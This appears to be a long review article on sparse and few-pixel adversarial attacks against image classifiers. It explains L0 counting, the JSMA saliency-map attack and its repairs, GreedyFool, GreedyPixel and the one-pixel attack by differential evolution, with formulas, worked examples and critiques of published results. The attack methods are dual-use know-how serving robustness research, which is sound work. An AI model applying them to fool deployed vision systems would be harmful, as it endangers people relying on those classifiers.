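# Sparse and few-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers

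## The few-pixel threat model and how changes are counted

A sparse adversarial attack causes an image classifier to misclassify an image by changing only a few of its pixels, sometimes just one. Each changed pixel can take any colour, so a dark grey pixel can become bright yellow. Most research on adversarial attacks concerns dense attacks, which change all or nearly all pixels by amounts too small to notice.

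An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. For an image x with correct class y, the margin is

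m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x),

where f_j(x) is the logit of class j. If a photograph of a cat gets 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 0.8. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

An adversarial example is an input that stays close to a correctly classified original but is misclassified. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out such inputs for image networks. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of closeness an ill-posed problem, because what people can perceive is subjective, and notes that researchers commonly use a norm, a measure of the size of the change, as a stand-in. For sparse attacks, the norm has little to do with invisibility. Croce and Hein (2019),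 in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the altered pixels usually differ completely in colour from their neighbours and are easy to spot. The correct label stays the same because a person can still recognise the object from the unchanged pixels. Croce and Hein compare such changes to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen.

### Four measures of size

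Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one entry for each input number. Researchers scale those numbers to run from 0 to 1. Four norms of δ recur in the literature:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries i with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of the largest change to any entry, so it can be small even when every entry changes. The L0 norm counts the entries that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The literature calls L0 a norm, although it is not a true one, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves this count unchanged.

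The share of an image that one pixel makes up depends on the dataset, and three datasets dominate the field. MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which most networks take in at 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Five pixels are about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.01% of an ImageNet image at that size.

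### Pixels and colour channels

A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 input entries. Papers differ on which they count. Croce and Hein define the L0 distance for colour images as the number of pixels in which any channel changes. Carlini and Wagner count the same way, and consider it meaningless to let an attacker alter one colour plane but not another. They note that the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early sparse method, counts each changed channel separately, so a pixel changed in all three channels counts as three. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts pixels, while *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts entries and lets the attack alter all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image independently.

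No fixed factor converts the number of changed entries into the number of changed pixels. In a three-channel image, a perturbation that changes 24 entries may change as few as 8 pixels or as many as 24. The best perturbation also depends on which count is limited. A limit on entries can favor changing one channel in each of many pixels. Under a limit on pixels, changing a pixel's second and third channels doesn't add to the count, so an attacker has no reason to leave them alone.

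The counting rule can reverse the ranking of attacks. Cinà and colleagues allowed 24 changed entries and found their attack σ-zero stronger than the random-search attack Sparse-RS on all four CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison. On one model, the success rates were 77% and 73%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the same two attacks at 20 pixels, on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist dense attacks. Sparse-RS was stronger in that comparison, leaving 6 to 18% of the images correctly classified, while σ-zero left 19 to 37%. The models and the number of search steps also differed, so the counting rule may not explain the whole reversal. But σ-zero minimises the number of changed entries, which puts it at a disadvantage when the comparison counts changed pixels.

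### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in this literature acts only after training and changes only the input. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) sorts attackers by knowledge and by aim. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and can compute its gradients, the slopes of the margin or of a similar loss with respect to each input entry. A black-box attacker can only send images and see the output. The attack is score-based if that output includes class probabilities, and decision-based if it is only the label. White-box access is usually the stronger position, except where gradient masking, a mismatch between a model's gradients and its real weak points, misleads the attack.

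A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes, so its smallest successful perturbation is never larger than that of a targeted attack on the same image.

Attacks also differ in the question they put to the model. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, gives the two standard forms. Adapted to few-pixel changes, the fixed-budget problem is

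maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1,

and the minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₀, subject to a wrong prediction at x + δ and the same limits on the entries.

A fixed-budget attack can change up to k pixels and does not minimize the number it changes, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the fewest pixels that cause a misclassification. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that a single minimum-norm run gives the model's accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each k.

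Two scores summarise the outcome over a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The success rate is the share of images that the attack breaks, but its denominator varies. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then breaks 63 of those. Robust accuracy is 27%. The success rate is 70% if only the 90 correctly classified images count, or 73% if the ten original mistakes are included as successes that needed no change, as Cinà and colleagues count them. Minimum-norm papers often also report the median perturbation size, counting it as infinite for images where the attack failed.

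### A linear classifier under all four norms

A small calculation shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 input features and an image has margin 1. Moving feature i by δᵢ in the harmful direction lowers the margin by wᵢδᵢ, and each feature can move by at most 1. Ten strong features have weight 0.3, and the other 990 have weight 0.01. The table gives the smallest change under each norm that reduces the margin to zero or below. For the first three norms, flipping the prediction takes a slightly larger change.

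| Norm | Smallest change | How it arises | Share of the work done by the ten strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.078 | every feature moves equally: 1 / (990 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.3) = 1 / 12.9 | 23% |
| L2 | 1.0 | features move in proportion to weight: 1 / √(990 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.3²) | 90% |
| L1 | 3.3 | only strong features move: 1 / 0.3 | 100% |
| L0 | 4 features | three strong features remove 0.9, so the attack needs a fourth | 100% |

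Under L-infinity, the weak features contribute most of the attack's effect because there are so many of them. They are nearly useless under L0, where an attacker would have to change 100 weak features to match the effect of changing four strong ones. One figure also does not determine the other. If all 1,000 features had the same weight of 0.0129, the smallest L-infinity change would still be 0.078, but the smallest sparse change would grow from 4 features to 78.

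For a linear classifier, choosing which features to change is easy. Changing a set of features S, called the support, can lower the margin by at most the sum of their weights, so the attacker picks the k features with the largest weights. In a real image, some features can change more than others, since a white pixel cannot get any brighter, so the attacker ranks them by weight times the largest change available. For a colour pixel, the attacker moves each channel to whichever end of its range lowers the margin more, and the pixel's score is the sum over its three channels. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the ranking for each wrong class and keeps the best result. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that picking the highest-ranked features is optimal for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features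 and takes linear time.

The rule fails once features interact. Suppose the margin is 1 − 0.4a − 1.5bc, where a, b and c start at 0 and can each rise to 1. Changing b or c alone has no effect at the start, so both slopes are zero, and a step-by-step search with a budget of two features starts with a. That leaves a margin of 0.6, which no single further change can lower. Changing b and c together would have brought the margin to −0.5. Croce and Hein object to building up a perturbation one pixel at a time for this reason, since a poor early choice undermines all the later ones.

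### Why exact search fails on deep networks

No known efficient method always finds the best pixels to change for a deep network, and there is good reason to think none exists. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether flipping at most k yes-or-no features can change the prediction of a network built from standard ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. An efficient method for all such networks would therefore also efficiently solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

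Their proof starts from one of those problems, vertex cover, which asks whether at most k points of a graph can be chosen so that every line has at least one end among them. They build a network with one input feature for each point, whose output is 1 exactly when every line has a switched-on end, and 0 when all features are off. Starting with all features off, the smallest set of features that changes the output when switched on is the smallest vertex cover, so anyone who could always find the sparsest attack could also solve vertex cover. If, as is commonly believed, NP-hard problems have no fast solution, then no fast method can guarantee finding the sparsest attack on every network. The theorem concerns the worst case and yes-or-no inputs, so it does not imply that a particular trained network is hard to attack, and later research has shown that many are not. *SparseFool* (2018) and Cinà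 and colleagues also start from the NP-hardness of minimising the L0 norm and turn to approximations.

Projected gradient descent, the standard method for dense attacks, does not carry over either. It takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result back to the nearest allowed perturbation. Zhong and Liu explain that this suits L2 and L-infinity budgets because those sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed perturbations stays inside the set. The L0 set is not convex. With k = 1, an attack may repaint either the top left pixel or the bottom right one, but the halfway point between these two perturbations changes both pixels and breaks the limit. The count also provides no useful gradient, since it stays constant as the value of a nonzero entry in the perturbation varies and jumps only when that entry reaches zero.

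A dense attack can also advance in small steps and recompute the gradient after each, whereas adding a new pixel at full strength is one large step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error. If a pixel has C channels, and λ limits how fast the margin's slope changes as that pixel moves, the change in margin predicted from the gradient can be wrong by as much as λC/2. This bound does not shrink towards zero, because the step size does not. The same paper compared predicted and true changes for single pixels added partway through a search. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine CIFAR-10 models and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. Interaction between pixels seems to have been a smaller problem at those points, since the effect of swapping one pixel for another was very close to the sum of the two separate effects. Small interactions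 could still add up over a whole support of 20 or 50 pixels.

Testing every possible change is impractical. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose 5 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each chosen pixel could take only the eight extreme colours, with every channel fully on or fully off, a machine testing a million images a second would need more than 9,000 years for one photograph. For 20 pixels, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of pixels, even before colours are considered. Practical attacks therefore test only a minute fraction of the candidates. Any error an attack finds is real, but a successful change may exist even when the attack finds none, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper limit on the true figure.

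## Saliency-map attacks and greedy choice of features

The first few-pixel attacks applied the ranking rule for linear classifiers to deep networks. They estimate how strongly each input feature affects the output at the current image, change the highest-ranked features, and then estimate again. These attacks are greedy, meaning that they always take the step that looks best at the moment. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the earliest example, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a targeted white-box attack that requires the network's structure and weights but not its training data.

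### How JSMA picks pixels

JSMA starts by computing what Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, a table of the slopes ∂F_j/∂x_i. Each entry is the rate at which the output for class j changes as input feature i increases. For an MNIST digit, the table has 784 rows and 10 columns. The chain rule gives these slopes layer by layer, starting from the image. They differ from the gradients used in training, which are slopes of an error measure with respect to the weights.

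Papernot and colleagues trained a two-input network to compute the logical AND of its inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, although 0.37 and 0.43 both round to 0 and the correct answer is still 0. The forward derivative spikes sharply in that region and is small wherever either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change is enough to change the answer.

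The saliency map turns the table into one score per feature. For a target class t, write

aᵢ = ∂F_t/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σ over j ≠ t of ∂F_j/∂xᵢ.

The score of feature i is then

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

The first sign condition rejects features whose increase would lower the target class's score, and the second rejects features whose increase would raise the combined score of the other classes.

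Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. It adds up the two a values and the two b values, requires the first sum to be positive and the second negative, and picks the pair whose sums have the largest product of absolute values. In the paper's example, one pixel has slopes (5, 0.1) and narrowly fails the second condition. Another has slopes (−0.5, −6) and fails the first. Their sums are (4.5, −5.9), so the pair meets both conditions, with a score of 26.55.

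The full attack repeats one loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current, partly altered image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and take the best.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed step θ.
4. Remove any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the list of available pixels.

The loop ends when the network predicts the target class, the attack reaches its cap on changed pixels, or no pixels remain. The main experiments use θ = +1, which turns a pixel fully white whatever its starting value, so each pixel changes only once. Another version reverses both sign conditions and uses θ = −1 to darken pixels.

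### Probabilities or logits

The formula works differently on probabilities and on logits. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so their slopes with respect to any pixel sum to zero, and bᵢ = −aᵢ. The second condition then adds nothing to the first, and the score is simply aᵢ². Searching over pairs is also unnecessary, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest aᵢ, which a sort would find. The pixel with slopes (5, 0.1) could not exist, since its second slope would have to be −5.

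The second condition and the search for pairs both matter when the formula uses logits, because logits have no fixed sum. Papernot and colleagues wrote the formula for the network's output probabilities but computed it from the logits, the layer before the softmax. They avoided the softmax because its extreme slopes are a poor guide to how the network responds to each pixel.

Later papers used both versions, and Wiyatno and Xu (2018) compared them in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. On ordinary networks, the probability map needed far fewer changes, averaging 17.9 input entries on MNIST and 15.5 on CIFAR-10 for each image's easiest target class, against 52.0 and 42.2 for the logit map. The logit map did better on networks protected by defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on another network's softened probabilities and leaves the softmax slopes close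 to zero. On these networks, the probability map succeeded on only 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the logit map succeeded on all of them. The defence had masked the gradient without removing the weakness, so testing with the probability map alone would have made the model look almost invulnerable.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network that classified 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the features on average, about 32 of 784 pixels, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding 64.7% of the time in a smaller run, with 3.62% of the pixels changed. They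 attribute this to the information lost when pixels are removed. A simpler factor is that most of an MNIST image is already black and cannot get darker.

These figures depend on the cap, which was 14.5% of the pixels. At two pixels per round, that allows 56 rounds and 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. A higher cap did not raise the success rate much. The same limit came out of a study in which 349 people, recruited online through Mechanical Turk, judged whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with at most 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed.

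The study supports the claim that a person can usually still read the digit, but not the paper's stronger claim that people cannot perceive the change, because nobody asked participants whether the image looked altered. Even under the cap, the error rate rose from about 5% to 10%.

Some digits were much harder to forge than others. To measure this, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack at nine caps between 0.3% and 38.3% of the pixels. For each source digit s and target digit t, every cap gives a success rate τ and an average share of changed pixels ε. Their hardness measure is the area under the curve that these points form:

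H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ.

A high value means that the attacker must change many pixels to succeed often. In the main experiment, images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other classes, but 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets. The attack could only add white in these runs, which may be why the thin strokes of a 1 were so difficult to imitate. Most of the variation between source-target pairs came from the number of pixels needed to leave the original class. After that, the attack needed a similar number of further changes to reach any target.

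Computing hardness requires running the attack thousands of times, so the paper also proposes predicting it from the clean image using the adversarial distance, which is the share of features with a saliency score of zero in the first round. Averaged over 1,000 images, this distance tracked hardness closely enough that the paper suggests using its minimum to measure a whole network's robustness. But the distance depends only on the signs of the slopes, not their size. It is also specific to this attack's saliency map, so a high value would not rule out success by a different method.

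### The cost of searching pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of input entries. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs and a CIFAR-10 photograph about 4.7 million. An ImageNet photograph at 299 by 299 pixels, the size some networks use, has 268,203 entries and about 36 billion pairs. The attack would have to score all of these pairs again in every round. According to Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA does not scale to ImageNet but their own L0 attack does. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) left JSMA out of their ImageNet experiments in *GreedyFool* because it was too slow.

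### Repairs to the saliency map

Before running JSMA, the attacker must choose which wrong class to aim for and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both choices. Their non-targeted version lowers the score of the correct class and stops at any error. Maximal JSMA scores every pair of input entries for every class and in both directions, then makes the best change. It also records earlier changes so that it doesn't brighten and darken the same pixel repeatedly. On ordinary networks, Maximal JSMA with a probability map changed fewer entries than the original attack on MNIST (14.1 against 17.9) but more on CIFAR-10 (19.1 against 15.5). The original's figures, however, assume that the attacker has tried all nine targets and kept the easiest, whereas Maximal JSMA needs only one run.

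Another weakness lies in the sum over the other classes, which counts them all equally. Combey and colleagues give the example of an image with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest. An attacker who wants the second class gains nothing by pushing down classes that are already at zero, yet the logit map rewards it. The slope that matters is

∂ log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂f_t/∂xᵢ − Σ over k ≠ t of F_k · ∂f_k/∂xᵢ,

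where F is a probability and f a logit. Suppose a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the leading class's logit at a rate of 3, and lowers the logit of a zero-probability class at a rate of 10. The sum over the other classes is −7, so the pixel passes both of JSMA's conditions. But the target's probability would fall, since 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's slope by that class's probability, which turns the −7 into +1.5 and rejects the pixel. The probability map already includes this weighting, which probably explains why it needed fewer changes than the logit map on ordinary networks. Taylor JSMA also multiplies each slope by how much the pixel can still increase, so a pixel at 0.95 no longer ranks equal to an equally sensitive one at 0.1. Linear classifiers require the same correction when some features can change more than others.

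Both changes helped. The table shows Combey and colleagues' results for targeted attacks on correctly classified test images, with a cap of 56 rounds on each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST entries changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

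The original attack's success rate on MNIST is ten points below the 97.10% reported in 2015, although the network had nearly the same design and a test accuracy of 99.49%. On a second LeNet, with a test accuracy of 98.94%, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time. A half-point difference in accuracy accompanied a difference of about nine points in attack success, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the architectures have the same name.

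### Adding pixels, then removing them

GreedyFool drops the search over pairs and adds a second stage that can remove pixels from the perturbation. In the first stage, it computes the gradient of the margin at the current image and adds the pixel with the largest gradient. It then updates the values of all the pixels chosen so far and repeats both steps until the classifier errs. These values can therefore change repeatedly, whereas JSMA with a full step sets each pixel once.

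The second stage tests which pixels were needed. It restores the original colour of the pixel that changed least, then tries the remaining perturbation at a series of strengths. If the classifier still gets the image wrong at any of these strengths, the pixel stays restored. Otherwise the attack marks it as necessary and tests the next one. On ImageNet, with each channel limited to a change of 10 out of 255 brightness levels, Dong and colleagues found that the first stage alone changed 537 pixels on average and that the second stage reduced this to 427, so about a fifth of the greedy choices were unnecessary.

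The same team also replaced each gradient by its sign, which makes little difference in dense attacks. Here it raised the average number of changed pixels from 537 to 1,149. A dense attack on a 299 by 299 image adds up tiny effects over 268,203 entries, so errors in their relative sizes matter little. They matter more when the attack changes only about 1,600 entries. The experiment limited each change to 10 brightness levels, so it does not show that the sign works poorly when a pixel can go all the way to black or white.

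With no limit on brightness changes, GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 13 for JSMA, and ran about ten times as fast. Part of the gap in pixel counts may come from how changes are counted, since JSMA chooses colour channels separately. On ImageNet, GreedyFool's median was 27 of 89,401 pixels. The complete method also uses a learned map of where changes are least visible, which raised the average under the tight limit from 427 changed pixels to 552.

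### A fixed order, with every change tested

All these attacks need the gradients of the target model. An attacker without access to them can run the attack on a substitute network and hope that the altered images also fool the target. Combey and colleagues did this on traffic signs with a non-targeted Taylor attack that changed 5% of the input. It fooled the substitute on 99.9% of the images and the target on 77.9%.

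*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the substitute only to decide the order in which to try pixels. It computes the substitute's gradient at the clean image and ranks the pixels by the total size of their slopes. For each pixel in turn, it sends the target model eight versions of the image, one for each combination of high and low values in the three channels. It keeps the best version only if that version lowers the margin, so the margin never rises. Testing all eight colours is worth the queries because the gradient is a weak guide to colour too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist dense attacks, the colour suggested by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight in only 26 to 36% of cases.

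The pixel order is much less flexible than the colours. Wang and colleagues allow for recomputing it at intervals, but their printed algorithm does so from the clean image, which gives the same order again. A later pass can recolour a changed pixel but cannot restore it, since the original colour is not among the eight options. They also state that after one full pass no single-pixel change can lower the margin further, but this is true only if pixels do not interact. Changing a pixel may not help when the attack first tries it but may help once a later pixel has changed, and the attack retries it only on the next pass.

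With no limit on how far a pixel could change, GreedyPixel fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on every image, using an average of 318 queries. BruSLe, another black-box attack, reached 98.7% with 367 queries, but it could change only about 10 pixels. GreedyPixel had no pixel limit, and 318 queries are enough to try about 40 pixels. It does far worse under an equal limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave GreedyPixel the target's own gradients but let it try only the first 20 pixels in its order. GreedyPixel then left 48 to 69% of the images correctly classified on the nine models where Sparse-RS left 6 to 18%. This cut-off puts GreedyPixel at a disadvantage, because a pixel that fails its test still counts towards the 20.

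### When nothing corrects an early pick

Papernot and colleagues describe their method as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". A variant of the earlier example with interacting features shows which attacks can recover from a poor first pick. Suppose the margin is 1 − 0.4a − 0.1b − 1.4bc, so that raising b alone lowers it slightly and raising c has no effect until b changes. With a budget of two features, a greedy attack raises a and then b, which leaves the margin at 0.5, whereas raising b and c would have brought it to −0.5.

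Choosing features in pairs, as JSMA does, does not solve this. JSMA scores a pair by adding two separate slopes at the current image, so the score does not reflect that c has a large effect once b has changed, and the pair of a and b still ranks first. GreedyPixel would try the features in the same order and, without a limit, end with all three. GreedyFool would also add all three, but its removal stage would then discard a and leave b and c. This works only because GreedyFool may change more than two features before the removal stage.

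A greedy attack can choose the wrong pixel even when it may change only one, which rules out interactions between changed pixels. With one pixel allowed on CIFAR-10, GreedyFool succeeded on 12.4% of the images, while a gradient attack by Croce and Hein that restarts its search several times succeeded on 15.2%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the restarts. With two pixels allowed, GreedyFool succeeded more often, at 29.1% against 25.8%.

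Measurements from 2026 suggest that gradients can predict the effect of removing a pixel from an attack better than the effect of adding one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* stopped searches partway and compared predicted with true effects on four ImageNet models trained to resist dense attacks. The rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding a pixel, but 0.63 to 0.65 for removing one. On two of these models, the top 0.1% of unused pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. On all four models, an attack that only adds pixels therefore relies on the less accurate ranking. The advantage for removal was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where correlations across nine models ranged from 0.07 to 0.44 for removal and from 0.11 to 0.28 for addition.

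## The one-pixel attack by differential evolution

Gradients are often a poor guide to which pixel to change next. An attacker can instead test many altered images and use the results to choose what to test next. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) applied this approach to changing a single pixel. The attack is black-box and score-based, so it needs only the class probabilities for each image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already tried single-pixel changes, but only as the starting point of a local search that altered about 30 pixels, whereas Su and colleagues measured how often one pixel is enough to fool the classifier.

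Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph can produce about 17 billion different images, because the pixel has 1,024 possible positions and about 16.8 million possible colours. That is too many to test, but five numbers describe each change: the pixel's column and row, and its red, green and blue values. Su and colleagues searched over these five numbers with differential evolution, a general-purpose method.

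### Differential evolution

Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, introduced the method as a way to find the lowest value of a function. It never uses slopes, so it can handle functions with jumps, flat stretches and many local minima. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions, each a list of numbers, and starts with random candidates spread over the whole search space. It then takes each candidate xᵢ in turn, as the parent, through three steps:

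1. Mutation: pick three other candidates at random and compute v = x_r1 + F · (x_r2 − x_r3), where F is a constant between 0 and 2.
2. Crossover: build a child by taking some of its numbers from v and the rest from the parent, with at least one from v.
3. Selection: keep whichever of the child and the parent gives the lower value.

One pass through the whole population is a generation. To maximise a function instead, the method keeps the higher value.

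The difference between candidates in the first step determines how far the search moves. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so their differences are large and the children spread across the search space. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Traditional evolution strategies, by contrast, draw their steps from a probability distribution chosen in advance.

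Selection also keeps the population varied. A child competes only with its own parent, so a very good candidate cannot immediately replace all the others.

Storn and Price compared differential evolution with two forms of simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local minimum. Only differential evolution found the lowest point in all ten test problems. But they tuned each method's settings separately for each problem, and an attacker with a limited number of queries could hardly do that for every new image.

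### How the attack works

In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list (x, y, R, G, B). Su and colleagues used 400 candidates, up to 100 generations and F = 0.5. A population of 400 is large for five numbers, since Storn and Price used 5 to 100 candidates when they compared differential evolution with annealing.

The attack draws its initial pixel positions from a uniform distribution over the image. It draws the initial colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, so nearly a third of them fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. If the program moves these values to the nearest limit, many of the initial pixels have at least one colour channel at 0 or 255.

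The attack leaves out crossover, so a child takes all five numbers from v and cannot inherit its parent's position while changing only the colour. The search can still vary mainly colour once most candidates have gathered at the same pixel, because the differences in column and row between them are then zero.

In a targeted attack, the fitness function is the probability of the target class, which the search maximises. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is the probability of the true class, which the search minimises. On Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, the targeted attack stops early once the target class reaches 90%, although an earlier version of the paper by Su and colleagues gives 50%. The ImageNet attack stops once the true class falls below 5%. The true class could still have the highest probability at that point, because the rest is spread over 999 other classes, so the attack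 finally checks that another class has a higher probability.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a cat as a dog. The table shows what happens to one candidate in one generation, with made-up numbers.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Random candidate r1 | 18 | 9 | 240 | 220 | 30 |
| Random candidate r2 | 22 | 15 | 180 | 90 | 140 |
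| Random candidate r3 | 14 | 11 | 60 | 130 | 200 |
| 0.5 × (r2 − r3) | 4 | 2 | 60 | −20 | −30 |
| Child | 22 | 11 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Red cannot exceed 255, so suppose the program lowers it to 255. The child then represents an orange-yellow pixel at column 22, row 11. The attacker gives that pixel the new color in the original photograph and sends the result to the network. If the parent's pixel gave "dog" a probability of 0.31 and the child's gives 0.38, the child replaces the parent. The parent would have stayed if the child's pixel had given only 0.25. The program repeats this comparison for the other 399 candidates, then begins the next generation.

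The earlier version printed the update formula as x_r1 + F · (x_r2 + x_r3), but the second plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The standard method takes a difference there, and so does the final version. With the numbers above, the sum would put the child at column 36 of an image that has only 32 columns. This would happen often, because columns in the first population average 16.5 and their children would average 33. The untargeted success rates on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks are also the same in both versions.

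### Results on Kaggle's altered images

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16. In their main experiment, the test images came from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, this test set has 300,000 images, but only 10,000 count towards a competitor's score. The other 290,000 are there to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test set by hand. A random draw of 500 images would include about 483 of these on average. Su and colleagues found duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred images in the set, some with a few random bad pixels, and considered it a realistic sample of noisy pictures.

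They drew 500 images for each network and ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class. They counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine worked. The table shows these results and those from a second experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
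| Kaggle images, untargeted success | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Original test images, untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test images, targeted success | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |

The earlier version gives 72.85% for Network in Network on the Kaggle images, which is one reason the paper's headline figure changed. The number of images is also uncertain, because if there were exactly 500, every untargeted rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, and none of the three Kaggle rates is.

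The targeted rates have a different denominator, the number of pairs of an image and a target class. A rate of 19.82% over nine targets means changing one pixel could move an image into 1.8 other classes on average. For Network in Network and VGG16, the averages were 2.1 and 1.5.

The Kaggle experiment included images that the networks had misclassified before any attack. Su and colleagues treated each network's prediction as the true label, probably because Kaggle does not release the test labels. An attack on a misclassified image therefore counted as a success whenever changing one pixel changed the prediction, even if the new prediction was correct. Such images often lie close to a decision boundary, so including them probably raised the success rates.

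However, they cannot account for most of the difference between the two test sets. If the networks misclassified Kaggle's images at the rates implied by the table, and the attack succeeded on all the misclassified images, it would still have succeeded on at least 56% of the correctly classified images on each network, compared with 22.60 to 35.20% on the original test set.

### Results on the original test set

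For the second experiment, Su and colleagues used only images that the networks classified correctly. They ran untargeted attacks on 500 of them and targeted attacks on 300. The untargeted rates in the table correspond to 113, 176 and 157 images out of 500.

They suggest that the attack did worse here because the networks are more accurate and more confident on clean images. But they had also retrained the networks and changed two of them slightly, removing a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation step from AllConv, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the images. The hardest network to fool also changed, from AllConv on the original images to VGG16 on the Kaggle ones.

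These results are easier to compare with other work because every success is a new error. If the retrained networks had about the same accuracy as in the table, their robust accuracy under a one-pixel attack was roughly 66% for AllConv and 57% for the other two. In a comparison with earlier attacks, Su and colleagues conclude that changing a single pixel can fool a network on most natural images. The success rates they list there, 35.20% and 31.40%, do not support this claim, which holds only for the Kaggle set.

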